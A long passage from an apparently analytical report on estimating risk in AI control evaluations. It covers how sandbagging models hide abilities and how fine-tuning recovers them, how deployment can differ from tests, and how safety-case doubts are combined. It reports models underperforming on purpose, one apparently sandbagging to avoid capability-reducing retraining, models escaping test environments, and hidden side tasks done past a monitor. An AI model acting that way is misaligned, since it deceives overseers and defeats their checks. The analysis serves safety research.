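In that experiment the researchers knew which models were hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could detect sandbagging without that knowledge. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, and a second team had to identify the sandbaggers. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and Oak underperformed only on a set of computer-security puzzles. The other three were honest, though two had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion.

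After 160 hours without training the models, the second team had classified one of the five correctly and judged only Cedar fit to deploy. After another 80 hours, in which it could train the models, it had classified two correctly.

The elicitation results were much better. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of a task fully restored the performance of both sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, on that task, though the researchers confirmed this for Oak only after the game. Prompting was unreliable, and training the models to stop refusing requests recovered none of their hidden performance. Training on one task restored Cedar's performance on others but did not improve Oak's performance on its hidden skill.

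For a control evaluation, restoring the ability matters more than identifying the sandbagger. The second team struggled partly because training also improved some of the honest models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. A red team that only wants a strong attacker can accept the improvement whatever its cause. It may end up with a stronger model than the one that will be deployed. Oak gained about 35 percentage points from one demonstration, although its password added only 13. Such an overshoot makes the measured success rate too high, which is safer than making it too low.

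Scores alone rarely reveal sandbagging. Clinical psychologists catch some patients who fake memory loss because the patients score worse than they would by guessing, and doing so requires knowing the right answers. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) looked for the same pattern in small language models instructed to underperform, but the models favoured particular answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. Cedar's makers had trained it to imitate a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked like that model's.

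### Harder cases

Fine-tuning restored hidden abilities more reliably than reinforcement learning in one set of experiments. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, trained a mid-sized model, Qwen3-14B, to hide its coding ability when a task looked like part of a safety test. It passed about 65% of checks normally and 20% when hiding. Reinforcement learning brought the ability back in a version lightly trained to hide it, but not in a heavily trained one. Fine-tuning on good solutions from a smaller model restored both versions within about 100 training steps. A second model hid its knowledge of biology. Reinforcement learning made its answers worse, but ten steps of fine-tuning on correct examples raised its accuracy from 80% to 98%, the level of an unrestricted model.

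Another approach is to alter a model's internal activity while it runs. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) reports that such an intervention restored the hidden ability in 28 of 33 runs on three models that had been prompted or trained to sandbag. The median recovery was 96%. A related paper, *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), calibrates its intervention on examples of the same model answering honestly. Such examples are easy to get from a password-locked model, but evaluators who suspect a model of scheming can't be sure they have any.

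The strongest challenge to these recovery rates comes from Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They argue that most earlier model organisms revealed what they were hiding so easily that success with them is little evidence about more capable models. They trained a model to search code for security flaws and report only those that a weaker overseer would also find. Before this training, the model found about 71% of the harder flaws, compared with 8% for the overseer. Afterwards, it resisted prompting and partly resisted further training, although its private reasoning still identified the flaws it withheld.

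Finke and colleagues list seven elicitation methods, none of which involved training on correct answers to the harder cases. That training was the most reliable method in the other experiments, so it might still have worked. But an overseer who can't find the flaws has no correct answers to train on, and evaluators may have the same problem when they want a model to carry out an attack that nobody has managed before.

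### From recovery rates to a probability

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* defines the quantities needed to compare these results. The topline is the model's performance when it answers honestly, the suppressed level is its performance when it sandbags, and the gap is the difference. A natural measure of recovery is then

share recovered = (performance after elicitation − suppressed level)/(topline − suppressed level)

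The gap for Jang and colleagues' coding model is 45 percentage points, so an elicitation that raised the model's performance from 20% to 56% would have recovered 80% of the hidden ability.

The analyst can estimate a probability by deciding how much recovery is enough and counting how often the method fell short. Fine-tuning on good demonstrations recovered nearly all the hidden ability in seven of the eight cases described here: three of the four tasks from 2024, both sandbaggers in the auditing game, and both of Jang and colleagues' models. By Laplace's rule, the chance that it falls short next time is 2/10, or 20%. The same rule gives 6/35, or 17%, for the 28 successes in 33 runs, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 31%. That interval is too narrow, because the 33 runs involved only three models and a few ways of making them sandbag.

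Each rate applies only to the method that produced it. A developer who relied on reinforcement learning can't use the 20% rate, because that method did so badly with the heavily trained models. A developer who only tried prompts should assume that they would miss most hidden ability.

### The size of the shortfall

A small shortfall in ability can greatly lower an attack's success rate, because an attack usually has several steps and all of them must work. Suppose an attack has five independent steps and the tested model completes each one 40% of the time. The whole attack then succeeds 1% of the time, the rate in the running example. A model that completed each step twice as often, 80% of the time, would succeed at the whole attack 33% of the time.

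The recovery rate allows a rough correction. If elicitation typically recovers a share R of the hidden ability, then

estimated full ability = before + (after − before)/R

where "before" and "after" are the model's performance before and after elicitation. In the table below, elicitation has raised the success rate per step from 20% to 40%.

| Share of hidden ability recovered | Estimated full ability per step | Success rate of the whole attack |
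|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 1.0% |
| 96% | 41% | 1.1% |
| 75% | 47% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 60% | 7.8% |
| 33% | 80% | 33% |

When elicitation recovers 96% of a model's hidden ability, almost no risk remains. The risk comes mainly from the minority of cases where elicitation largely fails, so the median recovery rate is a poor guide to it. The 30% value for h, the success rate if the evaluation is incomplete, fits a case where elicitation recovered only about a third of the hidden ability.

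The correction doesn't help when elicitation changes nothing. If "after" equals "before", the formula gives the same number whatever R is, whether the model was hiding no ability or elicitation recovered none of what it hid. In the auditing game, a developer who relied on training the models not to refuse would have seen no improvement in either sandbagger. Only positive controls can show whether a lack of improvement is evidence that a model has no hidden ability.

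### Trained to underperform or choosing to

All these rates come from models trained or instructed to underperform. A scheming model would decide for itself when to hold back, and there is reason to expect it to be harder to elicit. Greenblatt and colleagues note that a password-locked model can follow a simple rule, while a real model's reasons for hiding a skill could depend on its circumstances in much more complicated ways. They had also trained their models to perform the hidden skills especially well, which may have made those skills easier to recover. In a small experiment with models that learned to hide a skill from the start of training, recovery took two to four times as many examples.

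Taylor and colleagues add that a real sandbagger might adapt to the elicitation. It could perform well on tasks that looked like training and continue to hold back elsewhere, as Oak did in a simpler form.

Sandbagging may also be less of a risk than tests on these models suggest. Researchers designed some of the models to be hard to catch, and a real sandbagger would not have that help. A model that has to work out when and how to underperform may need to do so in its written reasoning, where evaluators can read it. Jang and colleagues found that current models can reason about holding back during training when they know enough about their situation, but have little tendency to actually hold back.

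*Propensities Please* (2026) describes an experiment closer to the real case, because nobody trained the model to underperform. Researchers fine-tuned the language model Kimi K2.6 on invented documents to make it believe that oversight was effective, then told it that a high score would lead to retraining that would significantly reduce its abilities. The paper concludes that a model might sandbag in these circumstances. This helps in estimating how often sandbagging occurs, but it doesn't provide a recovery rate, and nobody seems to have measured one for a model that sandbags by choice. On balance, the published recovery rates are probably too optimistic, because there is fairly direct evidence that recovery depends on how the model came to hide the skill, while the hope that a real sandbagger would reveal itself depends on its reasoning staying readable.

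### Letting someone else carry out the attack

Red teams can avoid part of the problem by having a human, or a different model with no apparent reason to hold back, carry out the attack instead of the deployed model. If the substitute is at least as good as the deployed model at every step, it doesn't matter whether the deployed model would have sandbagged.

Cedar, a 70-billion-parameter model, imitated an 8-billion-parameter one. If evaluators had distrusted Cedar and tested the smaller model instead, they would have measured roughly the same low performance and concluded that Cedar was as weak as it seemed. An older, more trusted model is usually weaker, so its success rate is often only a lower bound on the success rate of the distrusted model at full ability.

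Human attackers have the same limitation in areas where models now outperform most people. Finke and colleagues cite a 2026 report that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, is better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Few red teams could stand in for it at that task.

People can also help with one part of an attack and leave the rest to the model. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of simulated computer networks for testing AI agents, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 19% of its attempts at one type of task without help and in 36% when the testers told it where to look. The hint replaced the model's own search, so a poor search could no longer lower the success rate. But the model still had to do the other steps, and a sandbagging model could fail at those.

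The most useful substitute is therefore a combination of people and a willing model. People can supply the plan, and the willing model can carry out the steps where it is known to be at least as strong as the suspect model. The suspect model is then needed only for the steps that neither can do, and evaluators can concentrate their elicitation on those.

### Anthropic's argument about sandbagging

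Anthropic had to address sandbagging because its February 2026 report relied partly on Claude Opus 4.6 being unable to carry out long, complicated plans. It mainly argued that the model was unlikely to be able to sandbag on mathematics and software engineering tasks like those in its capability tests, because it had been trained to do well on them. This is reasonable for those tasks, since any tendency to hold back would have reduced the model's reward throughout training. The argument is weaker if the model was already holding back when that training began, as the models that resisted reinforcement learning were.

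The argument doesn't extend to tests of sabotage, which are closer to what a control evaluation measures. Anthropic had not trained the model to do well or badly on them, and it concedes that sandbagging is harder to rule out there. It still considers sandbagging unlikely, because of its experience with earlier models, the incentives in training and the difficulty of producing a model with consistent hidden aims. These are mostly reasons to think the model isn't scheming, so in the risk formula they lower s, the probability of scheming. An analyst who also used them to reduce the elicitation doubt would count them twice.

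Anthropic acknowledges in the report that it elicited sabotage only lightly. In one test, the model had to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing, and it succeeded 18% of the time. Anthropic refined the prompts but did not fine-tune the model for the task, and it accepts that the model might have done better under other conditions. It had little confidence in the results of a second sabotage test because the model was "clearly under-elicited".

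Anthropic also reports a rough positive control, in which its automated auditor caught 7 of 10 models that researchers had instructed to behave badly. One of the three it missed was deliberately underperforming at research in a way that could pass for ordinary weakness. A single case is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with the auditing game, in which the evaluators mistook Cedar for a weaker model.

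### Setting the doubt at 10%

In the running example, the analyst must estimate the probability that the tested model fell materially short of what the deployed model could do. Suppose the developer fine-tuned the model on good demonstrations of the attack's steps. The analyst gives a 30% chance that something important, such as poor tools, a tight budget or sandbagging, was holding the model back before fine-tuning. Laplace's rule gave a 20% chance that fine-tuning would fail to restore a hidden ability, but the analyst raises this to one third because the model organisms were probably easier than real cases. The elicitation doubt is then 30% × 1/3, or 10%.

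Both inputs are judgements, and the 30% in particular is not based on any data. A scheming model would have more reason than most to hide its full ability, so the overall risk estimate has to account for this.

The best evidence for lowering the 10% would be positive controls made from the deployed model itself, on the same kind of task, by people who tried hard to make the skill difficult to recover. If the developer's method restored the skill in all 20 of 20 controls, Laplace's rule would put its chance of failure at 1/22, and the elicitation doubt would fall to about 1.4%. A cautious analyst might go no lower than 3%, because even these controls would be models trained to underperform. It would also help if a human expert attempted the same steps and did no better than the model, provided the expert was skilled enough to be a fair substitute.

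Other findings would raise the elicitation doubt. If the developer had only tried different prompts, the chance of missing a hidden ability might be 80% instead of one third, and the doubt would be 24%. The analyst should also raise the 30% if the success rate was still climbing at the largest token budget, or if a late change to the scaffolding had doubled it. Raising the 30% to 60%, with fine-tuning as before, would make the doubt 20%.

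## The chance that deployment differs from the test

Even if a red team finds the best attack strategy and runs it with a model at full ability, the deployed model may have different tasks, wider access or weaker safeguards. The deployment doubt is the probability that such differences make the measured rate materially lower than the real one.

### What can change after the test

In the table below, a route is any way of reaching the model, such as a public app, a programming interface or a company's internal tool.

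| Difference | Effect on the success rate | Does a red team told to attack cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Some tasks bring the model closer to things it could damage | Only for tasks in the test |
| Tools and permissions | New access can make an impossible strategy possible | Only for access the tested model had |
| Number of attempts | More attempts make one success more likely | Yes, if each trial is a whole campaign |
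| Safeguards missing on some routes | The attack meets less resistance | No, unless the team may search the live system for gaps |
| Later model versions | An abler model completes more of the steps | No, the evaluators have to repeat the test |
| Recognition of the test | The model can behave well only while watched | Mostly, because the red team decides to attack |

Results with one set of tools may not hold with another. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that two of its models showed "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse" in certain settings where they operated a computer. Those tests concerned harmful requests, but a red team that never gave its model a computer to operate would similarly have no results for those settings.

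Safeguards can differ between routes by design. Anthropic's (2026) system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes the two as configurations of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A success rate measured with one configuration's safeguards can't simply be applied to the other.

Developers also replace their models every few months. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the research organisation METR limits its claims to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, which excludes the later Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) studied Claude Opus 4 but also set out the conditions under which the same analysis would cover a future model. Results might carry over because a company trains its models in similar ways, an assumption that *Making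 sense of the misalignment risk model* finds in a later Anthropic report. Similar training is some reason to expect similar aims, but a much weaker reason to expect similar success rates, because those depend on ability. In the earlier example of a five-step attack, a new version that completed each step 50% of the time instead of 40% would triple the attack's success rate, from 1% to 3%.

A model's ability to recognise tests adds little to the uncertainty about whether deployment differs from the test, because in a control evaluation the red team tells the model to attack. The model could still attack badly on purpose, but the uncertainty about elicitation already includes that possibility.

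Models can also mistake the real world for a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes evaluations in which models were told that their environment was simulated. When the models later found evidence of a real internet connection, they may have interpreted it to fit that belief. A scheming model this bad at telling tests from deployment would sometimes attack during a test or pass up a real opportunity, and either mistake would make it less dangerous.

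The people operating the safeguards may recognise a test more easily than the model does. A reviewer who knows that a red team is at work this week will probably read the logs more carefully than usual. The red team can't correct for this by attacking harder, but the evaluators can avoid it by not telling the reviewers when the test is.

### Linking the test to deployment

A success rate of 1% in the test is logically compatible with any success rate in deployment, even 100%. To infer the deployment rate from the test rate, an analyst needs a linking assumption, a claim about how test and deployment conditions are related.

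Divide the conditions into situations, each a combination of task, tools, safeguards and anything else that affects an attack. Let tᵢ be the share of test attempts made in situation i, dᵢ the share of deployment attempts made there, and rᵢ the attack's success rate there. Then

test rate = t₁r₁ + t₂r₂ + …

deployment rate = d₁r₁ + d₂r₂ + …

Using the same rᵢ in both lines is already an assumption, namely that an attack works equally well in the same situation whether or not it is a test. Now suppose also that no situation is more than M times as frequent in deployment as in the test, so that every dᵢ is at most M × tᵢ. Replacing each dᵢ with M × tᵢ can only increase the second sum, so

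deployment rate ≤ M × test rate

If M is 3, the 1% in the running example becomes at most 3%. For it to reach 30%, the value used for h, some situation would have to be at least 30 times as frequent in deployment as in the test.

No smaller multiplier would be safe in general. If one situation is M times as frequent in deployment, an attack that works only in that situation will succeed M times as often. In *Compositionality in Time Series*, Hagmann, Staniek and Riezler (2025) use a theorem to reason in the opposite direction, inferring how similar real and artificial hospital data are from the ratio of a forecasting model's errors on them. Statisticians often assume a limit on such frequency ratios when they check how much a conclusion depends on the available data, according to *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024).

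Engineers who test nuclear protection systems, which shut down a reactor when something goes wrong, have the same problem. The standard calculation of these systems' reliability assumes that each kind of emergency is as common in the tests as in operation. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, calculate how the result changes when that assumption is false. In their example, a system passes 3,000 simulated emergencies of five kinds without a failure, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.1% on its failure rate. Only six of the tests, or 0.2%, were of the rarest kind. If that kind made up 10.2% of emergencies in operation, it would be 51 times as common as in the tests. Multiplying the bound by 51 gives a new bound of 5.1%, and an exact calculation gives 4.0%.

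The remedy takes few extra tests if the testers know where the weak point is. With 300 more tests of the rarest kind, a shift of ten percentage points towards any one kind would raise the bound by a factor of only about 2.3. With 300 more tests of every kind, the original bound of 0.1% would hold for any such shift.

An evaluator who has recorded the success rate in each situation can get a more precise figure than the general bound. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes how to re-weight test results so that each class of test counts in proportion to its expected frequency in operation. Suppose 90% of a red team's attempts were during ordinary coding, where the attack worked 0.5% of the time, and 10% were during server maintenance, where it worked 5.5% of the time. The overall success rate in the test is 1%. If maintenance makes up 40% of the deployed model's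 work, re-weighting gives an estimated success rate of 2.5% in deployment. The general bound, with M equal to 4, shows only that the rate is at most 4%.

But even 2.5% is too low for a scheming model that can choose when to attack. The shares in the formula are shares of attacks, and such a model might attack only during maintenance, when the rate is 5.5%. A red team should therefore be free to choose when to attack, as the model would be. Its best strategy will then already include waiting for server maintenance, and the measured rate will be 5.5%. If the evaluators instead assign the red team moments at random, they should report the rate in the situation most favourable to the attacker as well as the average.

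### Situations missing from the test

The bound fails if deployment includes a situation that the test didn't. That situation's share of the test is zero, so no value of M is large enough. *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023) gives a simple example in which a variable takes one value in use that it never took in training, so the ratio for that value is infinite. Re-weighting the test results can't help either, because the test has no results for that situation.

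More tests of the familiar situations don't help. *Certify or Refuse* (2026), on when a statistical guarantee survives a change of conditions, finds that in this case the limit depends on the size of the untested share, "with no role for sample sizes". An analyst can still write

deployment rate ≤ M × test rate + w

where w is the share of deployment attempts in untested situations and M applies to all the others. This bound assumes the worst, that every attack in an untested situation succeeds. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) makes a similar repair for AI systems that work in many steps and may wander into states nobody tested. It adds a term for the shift in conditions, and requires testers to bound that term or estimate it independently.

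If 2% of the deployed model's work arrives by a route that lacks a safeguard, w is 2% for a model that attacks at random. With M taken as 1, the success rate could then be as high as 3% instead of 1%. A scheming model that notices the gap could make all its attacks there, so w would be 100% and the bound would be useless. The remaining question is how likely the developer is to have such a gap without knowing it.

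### Conditions that turned out to be false

Two disclosures from 2026 suggest that developers can be wrong about basic facts of their own testing and deployment. At the end of July, Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. An outside evaluator's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. The office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman who wrote to Anthropic about the incidents, attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the company and the evaluator. Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

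Anthropic then searched its internal evaluations and found more environments where models had taken advantage of faulty settings, though none of these cases had compromised an outside system. It also cites OpenAI's disclosure that models had escaped a sealed test environment.

In these incidents, the evaluators were confident about a condition they could have checked, and they were wrong. The test environment was more open than planned, which isn't a deployment difference in the sense used here, because it gave an attacker more chances in the test than the evaluators intended. But in a control evaluation, the same kind of mistake could just as easily make the test harder for an attacker than deployment.

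The incidents are also hard to turn into a rate. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar refers to 141,006 evaluation runs that Anthropic reviewed, and asks whether the company can affirm that the three reported incidents are the only ones. Three in 141,006 is about 1 in 47,000, but the number of environments would be a better denominator, because one wrong setting affects every run in the same environment. An outsider can't work out the number of environments from the number of runs.

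The other disclosure concerned a deployed safeguard, the automatic filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which summarises the company's August 2026 risk report, the filters were inactive for eleven months on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic published its February 2026 risk report during those months without having considered these platforms as a source of risk. The company has since raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low.

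Anthropic reviewed the conversations afterwards, found no clearly concerning misuse and thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real-world risk. These filters protect against dangerous users, not a scheming model, but a control evaluation would miss this kind of gap because its red team would attack a copy of the safeguards as designed and never encounter the route that lacked them. Anthropic inferred "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

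A report can also make a test sound broader than it was. Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) three days after publishing it, to make clear that its red team had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system. A reader of the first version might have applied the result to parts that nobody had attacked.

We can't tell from these cases how often deployment differs from the test, because companies that found no gap had little reason to announce it and others may have gaps they haven't found. But the cases make it hard to defend putting the chance of a difference at 1% on the grounds that the developer knows its own systems.

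### What a record without incidents adds

A developer might answer that the model has worked for months without causing harm. Such a record can be strong evidence that an ordinary machine is safe. *Bootstrapping confidence* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) applies this reasoning to self-driving vehicles, treating each use as an independent trial with the same chance of a mishap. The operator begins with a limited deployment, where a mistake would do little damage, and expands it as safe operation justifies more confidence.

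An assessor can work out the level of confidence with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports, considers every probability distribution that fits them, and adopts the least favourable conclusion. The earlier calculation for an expert who was 99% sure of a failure rate was a simple case of this method.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give an example. An assessor is 75% confident that a safety system fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and wants to know whether it fails less than once in 10,000. The least favourable distribution puts 75% on a failure rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 and the other 25% on a rate only just too high. Call the two rates ε and b, and the starting confidence θ. After n independent uses without a failure,

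confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ/[θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

This rises from 75% at the start to 88% after 10,000 uses and over 99% after 40,000.

Salako and Zhao then drop the certainty that uses are independent. They add a second unknown, the probability that one failure is followed by another. When that probability is 100%, the first outcome settles all the rest, and a system that fails at rate b has a chance of 1 − b of a perfect record, however long the record is. If φ is the assessor's probability that outcomes are positively correlated, the least favourable case gives all of φ to a system like this, and the formula becomes

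confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ/[θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + φ(1 − b) + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

The last column of the table sets φ at 5%.

| Uses without a failure | Confidence if uses are independent | Confidence with a 5% chance of correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 40,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 500,000 | over 99.9% | 9% |

The confidence in the last column falls because even a good system sometimes fails. One that fails once in 100,000 uses has less than a 1% chance of completing 500,000 without a failure, so such a record begins to look suspicious. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists possible explanations, including that the uses were unrepresentatively easy or that nobody detected the failures.

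The collapse doesn't happen if the system might have no faults at all. If the assessor is 70% confident that it has none, a longer clean record never lowers confidence in the system, but with φ at 5% that confidence levels off at about 93%. After that, more clean operation can't distinguish a faultless system from one whose outcomes are perfectly correlated, so the assessor needs a different kind of evidence.

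A record with a few failures can support more confidence than a clean one, since isolated failures show that the outcomes don't all succeed or fail together and that someone is noticing the failures. But the record also needs enough detail about them. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a vehicle's safety monitor whose log shows when it made a mistake but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. They find that such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. A log of AI incidents has a worse gap, because an attack that nobody noticed leaves no entry. The fault that left Anthropic's filters inactive on one route for eleven months also switched off the logging there.

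### A model that waits

If a scheming model is waiting for a good opportunity, its harmless tasks are correlated, like the trials of a model that has recognised a test. Salako and Zhao's statistical model doesn't fully capture this. They note that it can't represent a system whose chance of failure changes over time, and a waiting model's chance of failure changes abruptly when the opportunity arrives.

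Suppose a good opportunity to attack comes up once in 10,000 tasks. If a developer has a clean record of 5,000 tasks, there is a 61% chance that the model never had such an opportunity. After 50,000 tasks that chance is below 1%, but a more patient model might be waiting for an opportunity that comes up once in a million tasks.

A clean record is mostly evidence about s, the probability that the model schemes. In the example, s starts at 10%. If there is a 90% chance that a scheming model would by now have made an attempt that someone noticed, the clean record lowers s to 1.1%. If that chance is only 10%, s falls to 9.1%. An assessor who expects a scheming model to wait should therefore lower s only slightly.

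The record is even less informative about the deployment doubt, because that doubt, like u, is conditional on scheming. If the model is scheming and nobody has seen an incident, it either hasn't attacked or has attacked unnoticed. Neither possibility is a reason to think the safeguards work as well in deployment as in the test. A caught attempt would be better evidence about the safeguards, although it would also raise s sharply.

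Staged deployment is still useful because it limits the harm a model can do early on and gives the developer time to find routes that the safeguards don't cover. But a model waiting for a better opportunity to attack could treat the early stages as a test, so good behaviour with few permissions is weak evidence about what it would do with more.

### Setting the deployment doubt at 10%

Suppose the developer in the running example copied its production environment for the test, keeps a list of routes to the model, and repeats the evaluation for every major version. The analyst gives a 20% chance that some route the model can reach lacks a safeguard that was present in the test, and a 25% chance that such a gap would make a materially stronger attack possible, which contributes 5%. The analyst also gives a 15% chance that deployment includes an important task, tool or permission that the test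 left out, and a 20% chance that this would make a materially stronger attack possible, which contributes 3%. The analyst adds 2% for small updates between evaluations and anything else, for a total of 10%. Adding the three figures slightly overstates the total if more than one problem can occur at once.

A 20% chance of a missing safeguard seems reasonable given the disclosures of 2026, but another analyst could choose 40% or 10%. That would put the chance that deployment differs from the test at 15% or 7.5%.

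Auditing every route would lower the deployment doubt. Checking a sample isn't enough, because if one of 60 routes has a gap, a random inspection of 20 will miss it two times in three. The developer could measure how good a full audit is with positive controls, by having someone disable a safeguard on a few harmless routes without telling the auditors. If the audit would find 90% of such gaps and finds none besides the planted ones, the failed-search rule lowers the chance of a gap from 20% to about 2.4%, and the deployment doubt falls from 10% to 5.6%.

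Frequent changes to the model's access would raise this chance. If a developer gives its model new tools every few weeks without repeating the evaluation, the chance of deploying it with important access that the red team never tested might be 60% instead of 15%. With the other figures unchanged, the deployment doubt would be 19%.

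## Combining separate doubts into one level of confidence

The analyst in the running example has separate doubts about search, elicitation and deployment, but the risk formula takes a single figure, u, for the chance that at least one of the three failed. Engineers who write safety cases for aircraft or power stations have the same problem, with many more doubts to combine.

### Two rules for combining doubts

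Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), they assess a case by asking whether its logic is sound, whether it survives deliberate challenge, how serious the remaining risks are, and how probable its conclusion is.

A safety case has the shape of a tree. The main claim rests on narrower claims, which rest on narrower ones still, until each branch ends in evidence. To get a probability for the main claim, an assessor estimates the probability that each of the lowest claims is true, given its evidence, and works upwards. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the method's manifesto, gives two rules for this. If a claim needs several others to be true, and those are independent, confidence in it is the product of the confidence in each:

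confidence = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

The second rule uses doubt, which is one minus confidence:

doubt ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

The sum of the separate doubts is an upper limit on the total doubt because it includes every case where at least one claim fails, and counts a case twice if two claims fail together. This limit holds whether or not the claims are independent.

In the running example, the elicitation and deployment doubts are 10% each. The search doubt was 28% after the red team found nine of ten planted weaknesses. Suppose the developer then plants eight more and the team finds them all. By Laplace's rule, the detection probability is now 18/20, or 90%, and the search doubt falls to 19%.

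The product rule gives a confidence of 0.81 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, so the combined doubt is 34%. Adding the doubts instead gives 39%. Without the extra planted weaknesses, the product rule would have given a combined doubt of 42% and the sum 48%. The provisional 20% for u was therefore too low on either rule.

### Failures that tend to occur together

The three doubts are unlikely to be independent. A rushed developer may give the red team too little time, skip the fine-tuning and leave some routes to the model unchecked. Suppose the analyst thinks the developer is equally likely to have been careful or rushed. The search, elicitation and deployment doubts are 8%, 2% and 2% for a careful developer, and 30%, 18% and 18% for a rushed one. The three doubts still average 19%, 10% and 10%, but the chance of at least one failure is 12% for a careful developer and 53% for a rushed one, an average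 of 32%.

When one failure makes the others more likely, the combined doubt is lower than it would be if the failures were independent and each kept the same overall probability. This is because the failures tend to occur together, which leaves more cases in which none occurs.

| How the three failures are related | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| The other two occur only when the search fails | 19% |
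| A rushed developer makes all three more likely | 32% |
| They are independent | 34% |
| No two ever occur together | 39% |

Clustering lowers u but raises the chance of two or more failures in the same evaluation from 4.4% to 6.2%. An evaluation that both missed an attack and tested a weakened model will probably understate the danger by more than an evaluation with only one of those failures. An analyst who lowers u because failures cluster should therefore consider raising h, the success rate if the evaluation is incomplete.

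Dependence can also raise the combined doubt. A red team with a fixed budget may spend so much on search that it has little left for elicitation, or the reverse. The failures would then overlap less than if they were independent, and the combined doubt would be closer to 39%. The running example will use 34%, with 39% as the upper limit if the three inputs are right.

### How certain each part would have to be

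In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Steve Barrett and five co-authors applied both rules to a small part of a safety case about cyber misuse. The claim was that a developer would detect any new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. The developer would have one day to detect the attack through monitoring, five days to revise its safety case, and one day to shut the model down. Each step had evidence and an assumption about that evidence, for example that a test of the emergency procedure had been realistic. A final assumption, that no time would be lost between the steps, brought the argument to seven components.

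Barrett's team gave the components invented confidence levels between 60% and 90%. Multiplying these levels gave 17%. The doubts added up to 150%, so the sum rule could not guarantee any confidence.

They then worked backwards from a target of 95%. If all seven components are equally certain, each needs a confidence of about 99.3%. The product rule gives the seventh root of 0.95, or 99.27%, and the sum rule gives 100% minus a seventh of 5%, or 99.29%. The team expected this to be extremely hard to achieve for any component, and the full safety case would have many more components. With 50 components, each would need about 99.9%.

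The control example has only three components, but 95% combined confidence would still require each doubt to be about 1.7%. To lower the probability that a stronger attack exists from 70% to that level, the red team would need a detection probability above 99%. To show that with planted weaknesses, it would have to find all of about 135.

Both rules make a more thorough argument look worse. If the analyst adds a 5% doubt about the judge that scores the attacks, the combined doubt rises from 34% to 38%, even though the evaluation hasn't changed. The 34% figure did not include possible errors by the judge. Two developers' combined doubts are therefore comparable only if they cover the same possible failures.

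In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, no longer recommend either rule for general use, because the results are very low for large arguments and depend little on how the argument works. They now choose the calculation according to how the claims are related. If each claim covers a different hazard, they take a weighted average of the confidence levels. If two kinds of evidence support the same claim, they multiply the doubts. If every step has to succeed, they multiply the confidence levels for the steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded.

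They put the seven-day example in the last group, so the product rule was correct for that argument. A control evaluation belongs there too, because any one failure makes it incomplete. Averaging its three confidence levels would give 87%, or a doubt of 13%, but the total doubt cannot be lower than the 19% doubt about the search alone.

The 2025 report also corrects the earlier paper by Barrett's team, which lists independence among the assumptions of both rules. The sum of doubts is a valid limit even if the doubts are not independent.

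### A panel of language models

Both rules need a probability for every component, and there is often no data to estimate it from. Barrett's team tried a version of the Delphi method, in which experts each estimate a probability, see a summary of the others' answers and then revise their own. The team used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the experts, with each copy assigned one of 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. The process stopped when the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds.

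The final estimate was an average that gave more weight to copies whose answers changed little between rounds. Barrett's team treats consistency as a sign of credibility, but a copy that ignores good arguments from the others also gets more weight.

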